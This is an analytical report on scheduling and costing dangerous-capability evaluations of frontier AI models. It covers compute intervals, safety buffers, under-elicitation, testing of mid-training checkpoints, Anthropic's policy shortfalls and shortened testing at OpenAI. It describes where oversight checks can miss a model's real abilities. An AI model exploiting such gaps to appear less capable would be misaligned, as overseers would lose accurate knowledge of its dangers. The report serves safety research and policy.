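Shortening the interval from 4x to 2x doubles the number of rounds, but both extra rounds fall in the first half of the run. Half the compute is still used between the last two rounds, when the model gains the abilities nobody has yet seen in any model. At 1.5x, the developer runs seven rounds and still uses 29% of the compute between the last two, while its testers have less than five days between the first round and the second.

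The 6x schedule leaves a smaller final gap than the 4x one because of where this run stops. If the run had ended at 24x, the 4x schedule would have put a round two-thirds of the way through. A developer that knows roughly where a run will end could move its rounds to reduce the final gap. In the run that ends at 16x, for example, one extra round at 8x would cut the final gap from 75% of the compute to 50%.

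### How long the testers have

If training continues during an evaluation round, the safety buffer has to cover the growth in effective compute. In 2023 Anthropic aimed for a buffer of 6x, so that its tests would trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. The policy also called for new evaluations if a test proved overly conservative, meaning that the buffer was larger than 6x and the model was not close to dangerous.

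To see whether a buffer is big enough, consider the worst case. A model scores just below the warning level, nobody raises an alarm, and training goes on. When the next round starts, the model has grown by the full interval, m. While the testers work, it grows by a further factor, g. By the time they report, it stands at m × g times the warning level, and the danger begins at b times the warning level, where b is the buffer. The developer is safe only if

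m × g < b

With an interval of 4x and a buffer of 6x, g has to stay below 1.5, which means the model must grow by less than 50% during the tests.

In the worst case for the 100-day run, the last tested model was just under the warning level. The dangerous level is then 6x, which the new model reaches on day 37.5, so results from a round that begins on day 25 are needed within 12.5 days.

More generally, suppose a round begins when a constant-speed run is T days old and lasts d days. The model then grows by (T + d)/T, and the condition becomes

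d < (b/m − 1) · T

With thresholds of 4x and 6x, testers have half as long as the run has already taken. The number of days depends on how fast the run scales up. If the same developer shortened the run to 50 days, or kept it at 100 days but aimed for 32x, its testers would have just over six days for the first round.

Testers have less than two weeks in this run because most of the growth happens in a short period. If growth were steady at the yearly average of 9x, they would have 2.2 months, the time effective compute would take to grow by half. Anthropic later aimed to finish an assessment within about a month, which would also be too slow for this example. Thirty days after day 25, the model has reached 8.8x, well past the 6x at which the 2023 buffer runs out.

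A shorter interval gives each round more time. At a 2x interval with the same buffer, the testers have twice the run's current age to finish a round, so a round that begins on day 12.5 has 25 days. They start earlier, and the deadline is still day 37.5 because the dangerous level hasn't changed. But the next round begins on day 25, when the first may still be under way.

A team that can handle only one round at a time must finish each round before the run grows by another full interval, which means d < (m − 1) · T. At short intervals this deadline comes before the one set by the buffer, and at long intervals it comes after. The two deadlines coincide when m is the square root of b, or about 2.4x for a 6x buffer. That interval gives a single team the most time for each round, nearly one and a half times the run's age.

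Pausing the run removes the deadline, because the model stops growing, g is 1, and any interval smaller than the buffer satisfies the condition. Ending the run similarly stops growth from pre-training, but post-training usually continues, and the growth it adds has to fit within the same factor of 1.5.

### When the tests underestimate the model

All of this assumes that the testers see everything the model can do. If their elicitation is weak, a model that seems to be just below the warning level is really further along. Call the error u, measured as a multiple of effective compute. If a model with u = 2 performs in the tests like one with half its effective compute, the condition becomes

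m × g × u < b

With Anthropic's 2023 numbers, g × u has to stay below 1.5. If the tests understate the model by a factor of 1.2, g must stay below 1.25, and the time available for the round on day 25 falls from 12.5 days to just over six. If they understate it by a factor of 1.5, even an instant result could come too late. With a 2x interval, this doesn't happen until u reaches 3, but no interval is short enough once u is as large as the buffer.

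Errors of that size are quite possible. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5x to 20x increase in training compute, and Epoch AI's newsletter gives a range of 5x to 30x for individual techniques. Reasoning training was equivalent to about a 10x increase on some science and mathematics benchmarks. A tester who missed a technique worth 10x would use up a 6x buffer before the model had grown at all. But these figures are for leaving a technique out entirely, and a team using a slightly worse version of the best method would make a much smaller error. In 2023, Anthropic committed to testing with close to its best elicitation, and counted a model as dangerous if post-training costing less than 1% of the original training could make it so.

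Even good elicitation goes out of date as post-training techniques improve. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Anthropic has informally estimated that post-training improves efficiency by 3x a year. Epoch AI notes that this estimate came with no reasoning. At that rate, new techniques alone could increase the efficiency of a tested, otherwise unchanged model by a factor of 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six.

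This matters for a policy that counts pre-training and post-training separately, as Anthropic's did from October 2024. A model could be just under the 4x limit for pre-training and just under the six-month limit for post-training, and so need no new assessment. Its combined growth would be close to 4 × 1.7, or about 6.9x, which is more than the 2023 buffer allowed for. With a three-month limit, the same calculation gives 5.3x, which is within the buffer but leaves hardly any time for the tests.

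A developer could choose a larger buffer, and Anthropic suggested in 2023 that it might do so at higher levels of risk, to allow for the pace of new elicitation techniques. The buffer would have to be at least 30x to keep a 4x interval, let the model grow by half during testing and tolerate a fivefold error in elicitation. At 9x growth a year, a model would cross the warning threshold more than 18 months before it reached the dangerous level of capability, compared with just under ten months for a 6x buffer. The company would have to put stronger safeguards in place, or stop training, that much sooner, for a model that may still be far from harmful.

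## Evaluating a model that is still in training

A model tested partway through training can't yet follow instructions well and will be out of date before the testing ends. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which applied from May 2025 until February 2026, describes a round of testing step by step. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, is organised around Risk Reports, so the older version is more useful for understanding a single round.

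### From the trigger to the decision

An evaluation round begins when someone notices that the interval has passed. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training with a weighted mix of automated tests, which in practice means saving and scoring a series of checkpoints. Tracking the other trigger, the six-month limit, only requires checking the date.

Next, the testers choose a checkpoint, as the policy's section on assessments allows them to do. The newest checkpoint gives the most current result, but an older one may already be partly prepared for testing. If training continues, each day of preparation uses up part of the safety buffer.

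The testers then fine-tune the checkpoint. A model fresh from pre-training continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so if asked how to grow a bacterium, it may respond with a list of more exam questions. Anthropic promised at least basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. Its testers use versions without the usual safety training, which developers call "helpful-only", because the company assumes that an attacker might trick the model into cooperating or steal its weights.

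How developers make the helpful-only version of a model affects its test results. For Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, Anthropic's testers removed refusals from a model that had already learned them. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the company as saying that this was inferior to training a helpful-only model from scratch, and that it could have damaged the model's capabilities or made them harder to bring out. A low score on a dangerous task might therefore result from removing the refusals.

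Testing starts with sets of questions and answers, which are fairly easy to design and quick to run, as Anthropic explained in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), but their format is far from anything an attacker would do. Anthropic hoped to find question sets that predict performance on more complex tasks well enough to show when slower tests are needed.

Sometimes an easier test can stand in for a harder one. Anthropic considered both of its thresholds for automating AI research ruled out if it could show that a model could not perform a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, since a model that can't do these tasks presumably can't replace a researcher. Once a model can do them, the company has to test for the full threshold.

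The slower tests each have their own difficulties, which Anthropic described in 2024:

- Agent tasks, in which the model acts on its own in a computer system, need realistic virtual environments. If a task involves the open internet, people have to review the model's use of tools by hand, and engineers must isolate vulnerable machines.
- Expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous help, lets people explore abilities that nobody has written a test for. It is less rigorous and harder to reproduce.
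- Human trials, such as uplift trials, take a lot of time and need enough participants, a good measure of how experts perform and careful statistics.

The slower tests are harder to skip under Version 2 than under the 2023 policy. Once a model needs a comprehensive assessment, a multiple-choice test alone is unlikely to provide strong enough evidence on every threshold.

A full round can be large. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists ten biological evaluations, including knowledge questions, virology tasks, an uplift trial on acquiring bioweapons and two separate red-teaming exercises. For autonomy, the tests include training a language model and writing a new compiler, and there is a further set of hacking challenges. (A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe it and how it performed in tests.)

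A model that fails because its tools were broken gets the same score as one that fails for lack of skill, so once the scores were in, Anthropic required its testers to check that they reflected the model's abilities and not the design of the test. The testers also had to leave a safety margin in case someone fine-tuned the model through one of Anthropic's products, or stole it, in the months after testing. Their informal forecast for the next round of testing had to allow for improvements in widely available elicitation techniques.

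The results go into a Capability Report. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team wrote the report and its Alignment Stress Testing team wrote a critique of it. Both documents went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the decision. Under version 2.2, if they decide to deploy, they share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

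If the company can't show that a model is far enough below a threshold, it must treat the model as having crossed it, adopt the stronger safeguards and check that the model doesn't need even stronger ones. For example, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but could no longer rule it out, so in May 2025 it released the model under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at the lower level.

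Under version 2.2, if a model needed the stricter security and Anthropic didn't have it ready, the company would monitor any other model in pre-training. It would pause that run if the new model's abilities became comparable to the first model's, which it defined as 1x or more in effective compute. The usual allowance of 4x would not apply, so the company would have to compare the two models often enough to notice when the new one reached the first one's effective compute.

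### Why an unfinished model can look weaker than it is

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, and a setting called the learning rate controls their size. Developers usually start with fairly large steps and shrink them towards the end of pre-training. Large steps make fast progress but keep the weights bouncing around a good solution without settling into it. Once the steps shrink, the weights settle, and the model's predictions often improve noticeably over a fairly short period.

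A checkpoint from the middle of a training run hasn't yet had the improvement that comes from lowering the learning rate at the end, so its score understates what the developer could get from the same compute by finishing the run properly. The usual remedy is to copy the checkpoint, train the copy a little further while lowering the learning rate, and test the copy. The main run can continue in the meantime, though the copy uses some extra compute.

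The learning rate can also delay the start of a round, because the company measures effective compute by comparing the unfinished model with finished ones. In the hypothetical 100-day run, the model really reaches 4x on day 25 and, in the worst case, becomes dangerous at 6x on day 37.5. If an unfinished checkpoint performs like a finished model with 30% less compute, the automated tests would not show 4x until nearly day 36. The testers would then have less than two days for the whole round.

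Anthropic didn't mention the learning rate in its 2023 evaluation protocol. Its more general warning, that performance may not grow linearly with compute in the middle of training, would cover this problem. But a schedule would be better if it addressed the learning rate specifically, because otherwise two teams could test the same checkpoint with and without a lowered learning rate and disagree about whether an interval had passed.

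The lack of post-training is probably a bigger problem. A half-trained model hasn't gone through the fine-tuning stages that turn a text predictor into a capable assistant, and some of these stages are slow or expensive. In 2023, Anthropic promised to do some fine-tuning partway through training and relied on the safety buffer to cover the rest. It also considered making the tasks easier to compensate, and wrote that at higher levels of risk it might do the full fine-tuning for every such test.

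A short fine-tune may have been a reasonable substitute for full post-training in 2023, when post-training was a small part of the work. It teaches a model to answer questions and use a tool, but it can't reproduce the effects of months of reinforcement learning on hard problems. Leaving out reasoning training could by itself use up the whole safety buffer. A developer could get a much better estimate by putting the checkpoint through the whole post-training recipe of its previous model, although the result would arrive later and would still miss any improvements to the recipe.

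Even with a well-prepared checkpoint, testers can run short of time for elicitation. They have to try different prompts, fix the tools, read transcripts to see why the model failed, and try again. One common technique, best-of-N, gives the model N attempts and counts the best. If a model solves a task on 10% of independent attempts, it has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten. A team that allows only one attempt would measure a success rate of about 10%.

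Whether 10% or 65% is the right number depends on the threat. An attacker can usually tell at once whether hacking code works, so ten attempts may be almost as good as a single perfect answer. Someone following instructions for a pathogen may not know which of ten answers is correct until much later, if ever.

Testers can save time by preparing prompts and tools on an earlier model, and after its 2024 review Anthropic began to keep a systematic record of missing techniques. But even with more time, testers would still have to decide when to stop trying to elicit a capability. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that there is no clear distinction between trying extremely hard to elicit a dangerous capability and simply training the model to have it. Under version 2.2 of its policy, testers should allow for methods that a moderately resourced group of attackers could use, but can leave out those that need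 confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure.

The 2023 policy also covered the case where these precautions failed and Anthropic discovered after release that a model could pass the dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic would then stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected the safety buffer to make complete withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

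### What the system cards record

In May 2024, Anthropic said its testing followed the schedule in its first policy, including tests partway through training. The tests covered cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

For the two Claude 4 models a year later, Anthropic reported testing multiple checkpoints, which it calls snapshots, as it had begun doing with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each model, it tested several checkpoints that had gone through broad safety training, several helpful-only ones, and the final release candidates. It tested them with and without extended reasoning where possible, and "generally repeated all evaluations on each model snapshot".

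That is much more than a single test before release. Going by this description, Anthropic didn't reserve a fixed set of tests for the final model, although the word "generally" allows for exceptions. Human trials seem the most likely exceptions, since each would need a new group of participants.

Anthropic found that some checkpoints did better on weapons-related tests and others on hacking or autonomy, so testing only one could have missed an ability. It therefore included every checkpoint's scores in the report for its decision-makers. This is a cautious way to rule out danger, although the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a little too high. The public sees less, because the card gives results for the final, deployed model unless it specifies otherwise.

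Anthropic's account of the release decision gives neither the number of checkpoints nor their dates. It also doesn't make clear whether any came from the middle of pre-training, the stage the 4x rule was mainly about. The checkpoints with safety training must come at least partly from post-training, but a helpful-only checkpoint might be a half-trained model with a quick fine-tune or a nearly finished one without safety training. Readers therefore can't use this account to check whether Anthropic tested the model each time its effective compute grew fourfold.

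The description changed little over the following year. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 again refers to multiple checkpoints of both kinds and a final release candidate. For Claude Mythos Preview, an outside summary of the card, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, also reports tests on several checkpoints and a final decision based on the release candidates and the trends during training. By then Anthropic was putting less emphasis on whether a model had crossed a given threshold and more on overall risk.

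OpenAI, in its April 2025 framework, and Google DeepMind, in its first framework, promised less about unfinished models than Anthropic did in its early policies. Both frameworks are plans, so they don't show what either company did with a particular model.

To compare the three companies' practice, a reader would need to know, for each checkpoint, how much of the training it had completed, what fine-tuning it had received, which tests it went through and when the results came in. For Opus 4, Anthropic described the fine-tuning and, in general terms, the tests. Without the other details, outsiders can't work out how far a model had advanced by the time anyone reported on it.

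### Where Anthropic fell short in its first year

In October 2024, Anthropic reported on its first review of how well it had followed its policy. It found four shortfalls and judged that all posed minimal risk.

The late round finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) explains that the teams used the extra time to improve the evaluations. At a steady growth rate of 9x a year, effective compute rises by about 2% in three days, so the delay itself probably did no harm. The same delay would matter more during a large training run. In the 100-day example, the model's effective compute grows by 12% between day 25 and day 28.

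In the same round, Anthropic replaced the autonomy tests that its 2023 policy had named as placeholders. It thought the new tests were better, but conceded that the policy could be read as requiring it to update the policy document too. Zach Stein-Perlman, who had raised the issue, also accused the company of wrongly treating its autonomy threshold as only a warning line. He withdrew that accusation in the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* after another commenter went through the wording.

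That commenter still thought the original test might have been a poor warning. It used five tasks and raised the alarm if the model passed at least half, meaning three or more. A model that could do 60% of such tasks would pass two or fewer about a third of the time, just because of which five the testers picked. Anthropic offset this by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, which makes the alarm more sensitive. It's difficult to say whether this was enough without knowing how hard the tasks were compared with the dangerous level.

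The third shortfall matters most for anyone planning an interval. In one area of risk, which it didn't name, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the promised 6x buffer. It said its techniques couldn't predict buffers with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. The time testers have depends on the size of the buffer, and without knowing it they can't tell whether a 4x interval is safe. It may be safe if the warning comes at a sixth of the dangerous level, but if the warning comes at half, the model could pass the dangerous level well before the next round began.

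Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, and expected it might need quantitative predictions later. This was probably reasonable while models were weak, since a badly measured buffer does little harm if the danger is still several intervals away. But it means the 6x in the 2023 policy was partly a goal, and other developers shouldn't copy the number as if someone had tested it.

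The last shortfall, the lack of best-of-N or step-by-step prompts in some evaluations, caused the sharpest disagreement. Anthropic had disclosed it in its internal Capability Report and believed that "the risk of substantial under-elicitation is low". In its announcement the same day, Anthropic wrote that these standard techniques might have produced "slightly better" performance.

Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't believe the first statement. He pointed to Anthropic's own report on Claude 3 Opus, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes. In that report, Anthropic expected that it had "substantially under-elicited" the model and that better prompting and further fine-tuning could make it much more capable. It particularly doubted its prompts for weapons-related tests. The Alignment Stress Testing team also wrote about possible under-elicitation. According to Anthropic, the board received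 the write-up and the US Department of Commerce received a summary.

A member of that team replied to Stein-Perlman with a more precise version: there had been significant under-elicitation, but the model was far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take it across them. Stein-Perlman had already accepted the second point, so the two agreed about the danger. But the reply supports Stein-Perlman's objection to the wording, because Anthropic had claimed a low risk of underestimating the model, which is different from a low risk of the model crossing a threshold.

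The difference matters because models get closer to the thresholds as they improve. In October 2024, the company could make a significant measurement error and still be confident of its conclusion. Seven months later, when it tested Claude Opus 4, it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. With a model that close, a missing prompt or a skipped best-of-N run could change the result.

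## What an evaluation round costs in compute, money and staff

A search found no published figure from any developer for the full cost of an evaluation round, though one may exist. Frameworks and system cards describe the tests, and sometimes how many attempts a model gets at each, but don't give their total cost. Anthropic wrote in May 2024 that around 8% of its employees worked in security-adjacent areas, but those employees protect the company's systems and model weights from theft, so the figure doesn't measure evaluation staffing or cost.

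Independent evaluators are more open, but they don't have complete cost records either. The philosopher Toby Ord asked METR for the cost data from its benchmarking, expecting this to be easy, but METR told him it wasn't. In the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), METR's David Rein said he wished he knew the exact cost of running models on its tasks, and he gave other costs from memory. Anyone estimating the cost of a round therefore has to add up the costs of its parts and guess some of them.

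### Fine-tuning the model for the tests

Anthropic's 2023 definition of a dangerous model allowed for extra post-training at less than 1% of the training cost, which could serve as an upper limit on the first part. For a training run that cost $100 million, that is up to $1 million of extra training, and for a $1 billion run it is up to $10 million. (These are round numbers for illustration, since the same search found no developer's figure for the cost of a frontier training run.)

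The 1% describes how much someone with the stolen weights might spend. Anthropic didn't report spending that much itself. Testers would have to spend about that much to rule out the danger by direct experiment, but they can spend less if they leave a safety margin for what they didn't try.

The allowance also bought more in 2023 than it does now. On Epoch AI's figures, 1% of the training cost would then have paid for repeating roughly all of post-training. Finished models now come with much more reinforcement learning, so testers who start from one may only need to remove its refusals and give it some practice at similar tasks, which probably costs far less than 1% of the training cost.

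### Running the tests

Question sets are cheap to run because each answer is short. Agent tests cost more because the model may work for hours. Evaluators usually measure the model's work in tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and writes.

The best public cost figures come from ordinary benchmarks, which don't test for dangerous capabilities. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800 in fees to model providers.

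Some benchmarks are more expensive. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), running a frontier model once through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, costs several hundred dollars. Running the costliest of three models through a related benchmark that includes images cost more than $2,200. These prices are for one attempt by one version of a model, and a developer tests many versions.

Hacking tests are closer to what the frameworks require. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular both gave models unusually large budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), attempts limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's attempts cost from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. AISI concluded that single attempts would remain affordable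 and that the expense comes from having to run many tasks several times each.

Anthropic had planned for much higher prices. Its 2023 policy allowed roughly $1,000 for each attempt at a task in its autonomy test, which Anthropic considered about equal to eight hours of a human expert's pay. With five tasks and ten attempts at each, the test could cost up to $50,000. Anthropic expected to stop early if a model was clearly making no progress, which would have lowered the cost.

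Without a rule like that, testing a model can cost more when it fails than when it passes. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), models attempted 68 open mathematics problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two for less than $300 each and ran out of budget on the other 66, so its run cost roughly $20,000, nearly the maximum. Developers hope their models will fail dangerous-capability tests, but if a model fails every attempt, they may have to pay the full budget for each one.

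Epoch AI then made further attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and different setups. The number of problems solved at least once rose to five, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. The successful attempts on the three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384 each, more than the standard budget allowed.

A safety tester has the same choice between a test that uses less compute and a more thorough one. AISI normally sets a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its suite of short hacking tasks. This limit makes models easier to compare but understates what they can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the estimate from roughly two hours to 14.

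Even 50 million tokens may be too few. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% when models had 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, with no sign of a plateau. On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many tokens as the last. On a healthcare benchmark, however, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget, perhaps because models can't check their own work there as they can with code.

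Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. Citing an AISI paper, Bowley reports in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that a run by Claude Opus 4.6 on a simulated attack against a company network used 100 million tokens, took around ten hours and cost about $80. At that rate, a billion tokens would cost $800. A human expert would cost $5,000 for a 40-hour week at the $125 an hour implied by Anthropic's 2023 policy.

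According to Rein, METR has used a limit of around 8 million tokens in its tests. He thought using that many tokens was at least ten times cheaper on the longer tasks than paying a person with the right expertise. METR's method involves around eight runs, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. If a suite had 200 tasks and every run used its full 8 million tokens, the total at Opus 4.6's rate would be just over $10,000.

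These conversions from tokens to dollars are very rough. The leaderboard run by Kapoor and colleagues cost $40,000 for 2.5 billion tokens, or $16 per million, which is 20 times the rate for the Opus 4.6 run. This is probably partly because the model keeps rereading its own earlier work in a long run, and providers charge less for text they have already processed. Prices also vary by model. Bowley notes that Claude Mythos costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, so the same 100 million tokens would cost about $400.

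*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching any given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year, while the cost of running the best model available rises by a factor of three to 18. The best models cost more to run because they are larger and reason at greater length. In an extreme case, OpenAI's o3 model cost about $3,000 per task at its high setting on a set of reasoning puzzles.

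The rising figure is the relevant one for a frontier developer, which always has to test its newest model. But the estimate is based on only a few record-setting models for each benchmark, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly flat. Agent tests will probably become more expensive, but the evidence is too limited to plan around a particular rate.

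Most of these figures are what a customer pays. A developer running its own model pays only for the chips and electricity, so it spends less, though it could have used the same chips to serve customers or do research.

### Experts, volunteers and permanent staff

*The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, a January 2025 article in Transformer, described red-teaming as slower and more expensive than benchmarks. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic expected world-class experts to spend "at least many dozens of hours" on each topic trying to get dangerous help from a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic required this before releasing such a model with its safeguards in place, but not in every evaluation round.

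If "many dozens" of hours means 60, expert time at $125 an hour would cost $7,500 per topic. Covering five topics (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and hacking) would cost $37,500. World-class experts may charge several times that rate, but the total would still be small for a company that trains frontier models. Finding enough experts in subjects such as nerve agent production who are available that month is probably harder than paying them.

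Human trials are likely to cost more because they need many participants, but the search found no published price for one. A trial with 100 participants working 40 hours each would cost $400,000 at $100 per participant-hour, including recruitment, supervision and scoring. These figures are assumptions, and a small trial in which people spend an afternoon answering questions could cost a tenth as much.

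Someone then has to read the transcripts of what the models did. For its autonomy test, Anthropic wanted a person to summarise from them why the model failed. If a model made five attempts at each of 100 tasks, reading the 500 transcripts at 15 minutes each would take 125 hours and cost about $15,600. The attempts themselves would cost $5,000 at AISI's average price. Fifteen minutes may be too low, since Rein told AXRP that he had spent the past couple of weeks labelling "many dozens" of attempts at SWE-bench problems. For a round with thousands of attempts, people can read only a sample or have another model read the transcripts first.

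The largest unknown in the staff cost is the size of the permanent teams. In May 2024, Anthropic named four teams that were building evaluations and improving its methods: the Frontier Red Team, Alignment Science, Finetuning and Alignment Stress Testing. It didn't say how many people they had or how they divided their time. Some of the teams also had other work, so even a full headcount wouldn't give the staff cost of a round.

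### Building the tests

A developer pays for much of this work only once, because it can reuse a good test on the next model. Rein thought creating tasks was the most expensive and difficult part of METR's work. Its staff either write a task from scratch or adapt a piece of real work. Adapting real work also takes effort, but it makes the task more realistic.

METR also pays people to do the tasks, to find out how long they take. Rein recalled that these human baselines had cost at least tens of thousands of dollars for the main set of tasks, and possibly low hundreds of thousands. If three people each attempted 100 two-hour tasks at $125 an hour, the baselines would cost $75,000, which fits that estimate.

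The same calculation for tasks that take 40 hours gives $1.5 million, which may be too low. Rein told AXRP that longer tasks need people with more specialised skills, who charge more and fail more often. He wasn't sure METR could keep measuring models this way once the tasks took weeks or months. A developer can avoid some of the cost by testing only whether a model completes a task, without timing people on it, but then a pass is harder to interpret.

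Developers also pay most of the cost of good evaluation software at the start. Kapoor and colleagues built a system that runs attempts in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, which cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. The model still uses the same number of tokens, but staff wait less and have fewer bugs to fix.

Once a model gets nearly everything on a test right, the test can no longer show that the model is safe, and the developer needs a harder one. Transformer gives the example of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions released in 2023, on which models reached human level within a year. Lab-Bench, a practical biology benchmark, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the benchmark's questions about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts.

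If a 4x interval lasts three to eight months, a set of tests that stays useful for a year will serve about two to four rounds. So a planner should spread the cost of building tests over a few rounds and expect to pay it again. The software and secure computers can be reused for several sets of tasks, but the tasks and their human baselines have to be replaced when models master the tasks.

### An illustrative budget

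The budget below is for one round on a finished model whose training run cost $1 billion. In the low case, the model is far from every threshold and the developer tests one version. In the high case, the model is near several thresholds and the developer tests five versions. Prices come from the sources above where they give them, while the quantities and salaries are assumptions. The budget leaves out the cost of any delay to training or release.

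| Item | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for the tests | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Agent tests | $5,000 | $2 million |
| Expert red-teaming | $12,500 | $300,000 |
| Human trials | None | $400,000 |
| Permanent staff | $125,000 | $3 million |
| Subtotal, paid every round | $242,500 | $15.7 million |
| One-third of the cost of building the tests | $50,000 | $1.5 million |
| Total | $292,500 | $17.2 million |

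Fine-tuning costs 0.01% as much as training in the low case and 1% as much in the high case. In the low case, agent tests consist of five attempts at each of 100 tasks, at AISI's average of $10 per attempt. In the high case, each version of the model makes ten attempts at each of 200 tasks, at $100 per attempt, and ten attempts at each of 20 very long tasks, at $1,000 per attempt.

For red-teaming, the low case assumes 50 hours on each of two topics at $125 an hour, and the high case assumes 200 hours on each of five topics at $300. Staff costs cover five people for one month at $25,000 each in the low case, and 30 people for two months at $50,000 a month in the high case. Building the tests costs $150,000 in the low case and $4.5 million in the high case, and the developer uses them for three rounds.

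The high total is almost 60 times the low one, mostly because of fine-tuning. A developer that spends the full 1% on fine-tuning pays more for it than for everything else combined. If it spent only 0.1%, the high total would fall from $17.2 million to $8.2 million. In the low case, staff is the largest item. For estimating a real developer's costs, it is therefore more useful to know how much fine-tuning its testers do and how many testers it has than how many tokens they use.

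Agent tests make up less than 2% of the low total. Raising the spending on each attempt tenfold, to $100, would add $45,000 to the round. A company that has just spent $1 billion on training has little reason to save that money by using a token limit that might hide a dangerous ability. The argument is weaker in the high case, where agent tests already cost $2 million. If their cost rose at the rates Gundlach and colleagues found for the best models, the same tests would cost between $6 million and $36 million after one year.

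The round costs about 0.03% as much as the $1 billion training run in the low case and 1.7% in the high case. For a $100 million run, fine-tuning costs a tenth as much, but experts, staff and tokens cost the same, so the totals are about $200,000 and $8.2 million, or 0.2% and 8.2% of the training cost. The higher figure would be a noticeable expense for a smaller company, which might also have trouble finding 30 people to do the work.

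For comparison, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models for dangerous behaviour adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, though this varies a lot between kinds of work. At that rate, a company that used $100 million worth of monitored inference in a year would pay about $20 million for monitoring, more than the high-case cost of an evaluation round. But monitoring is a continuous cost that grows with model use, while a developer pays for an evaluation round each time it holds one.

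A round in the middle of training could cost much more than in the low case, because the checkpoint may first need extra training with a falling learning rate. Assuming that this takes 5% of the compute used so far, it would add $12.5 million to a round held a quarter of the way through the $1 billion run and $25 million to one held halfway through. Preparing the checkpoint could then cost far more than running the tests. A developer could avoid this cost by skipping the extra training and relying on a larger safety buffer.

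## What evaluations have cost in delay

An evaluation round can delay a developer, and a few weeks of delay may cost it more than the whole budget for the tests. The developer may hold back a finished model from customers until the testers report, or pause a training run at a checkpoint until it has the result. Both delays increase with the number and length of the rounds, so both count toward the cost of the evaluation interval.

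Companies also stop work because their safeguards aren't ready, for instance when they find that a model is good at hacking and the computers it trains on aren't secure enough to contain it. A test may reveal the problem, but the delay then lasts until the company fixes the safeguards, however often it tests. Most of the delays that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 were of this kind, so they provide little evidence of how much delay an evaluation interval causes.

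### Release dates and testing time

According to Windows Central, testers had up to six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and they found dangerous capabilities two months in. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its models (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the new model as o3.

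OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation probably explains part of the time saved, because GPT-4's testers had to work out what to look for, while later teams could start with existing tests and run many of them at once. But automation does much less to speed up uplift trials or the fine-tuning needed to bring out hidden abilities. The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI had run its specialised misuse tests, which involve such fine-tuning, only on older and less capable models. The Decoder points out that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuned result on a biological task for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI therefore seems to have saved some of the time by leaving work out.

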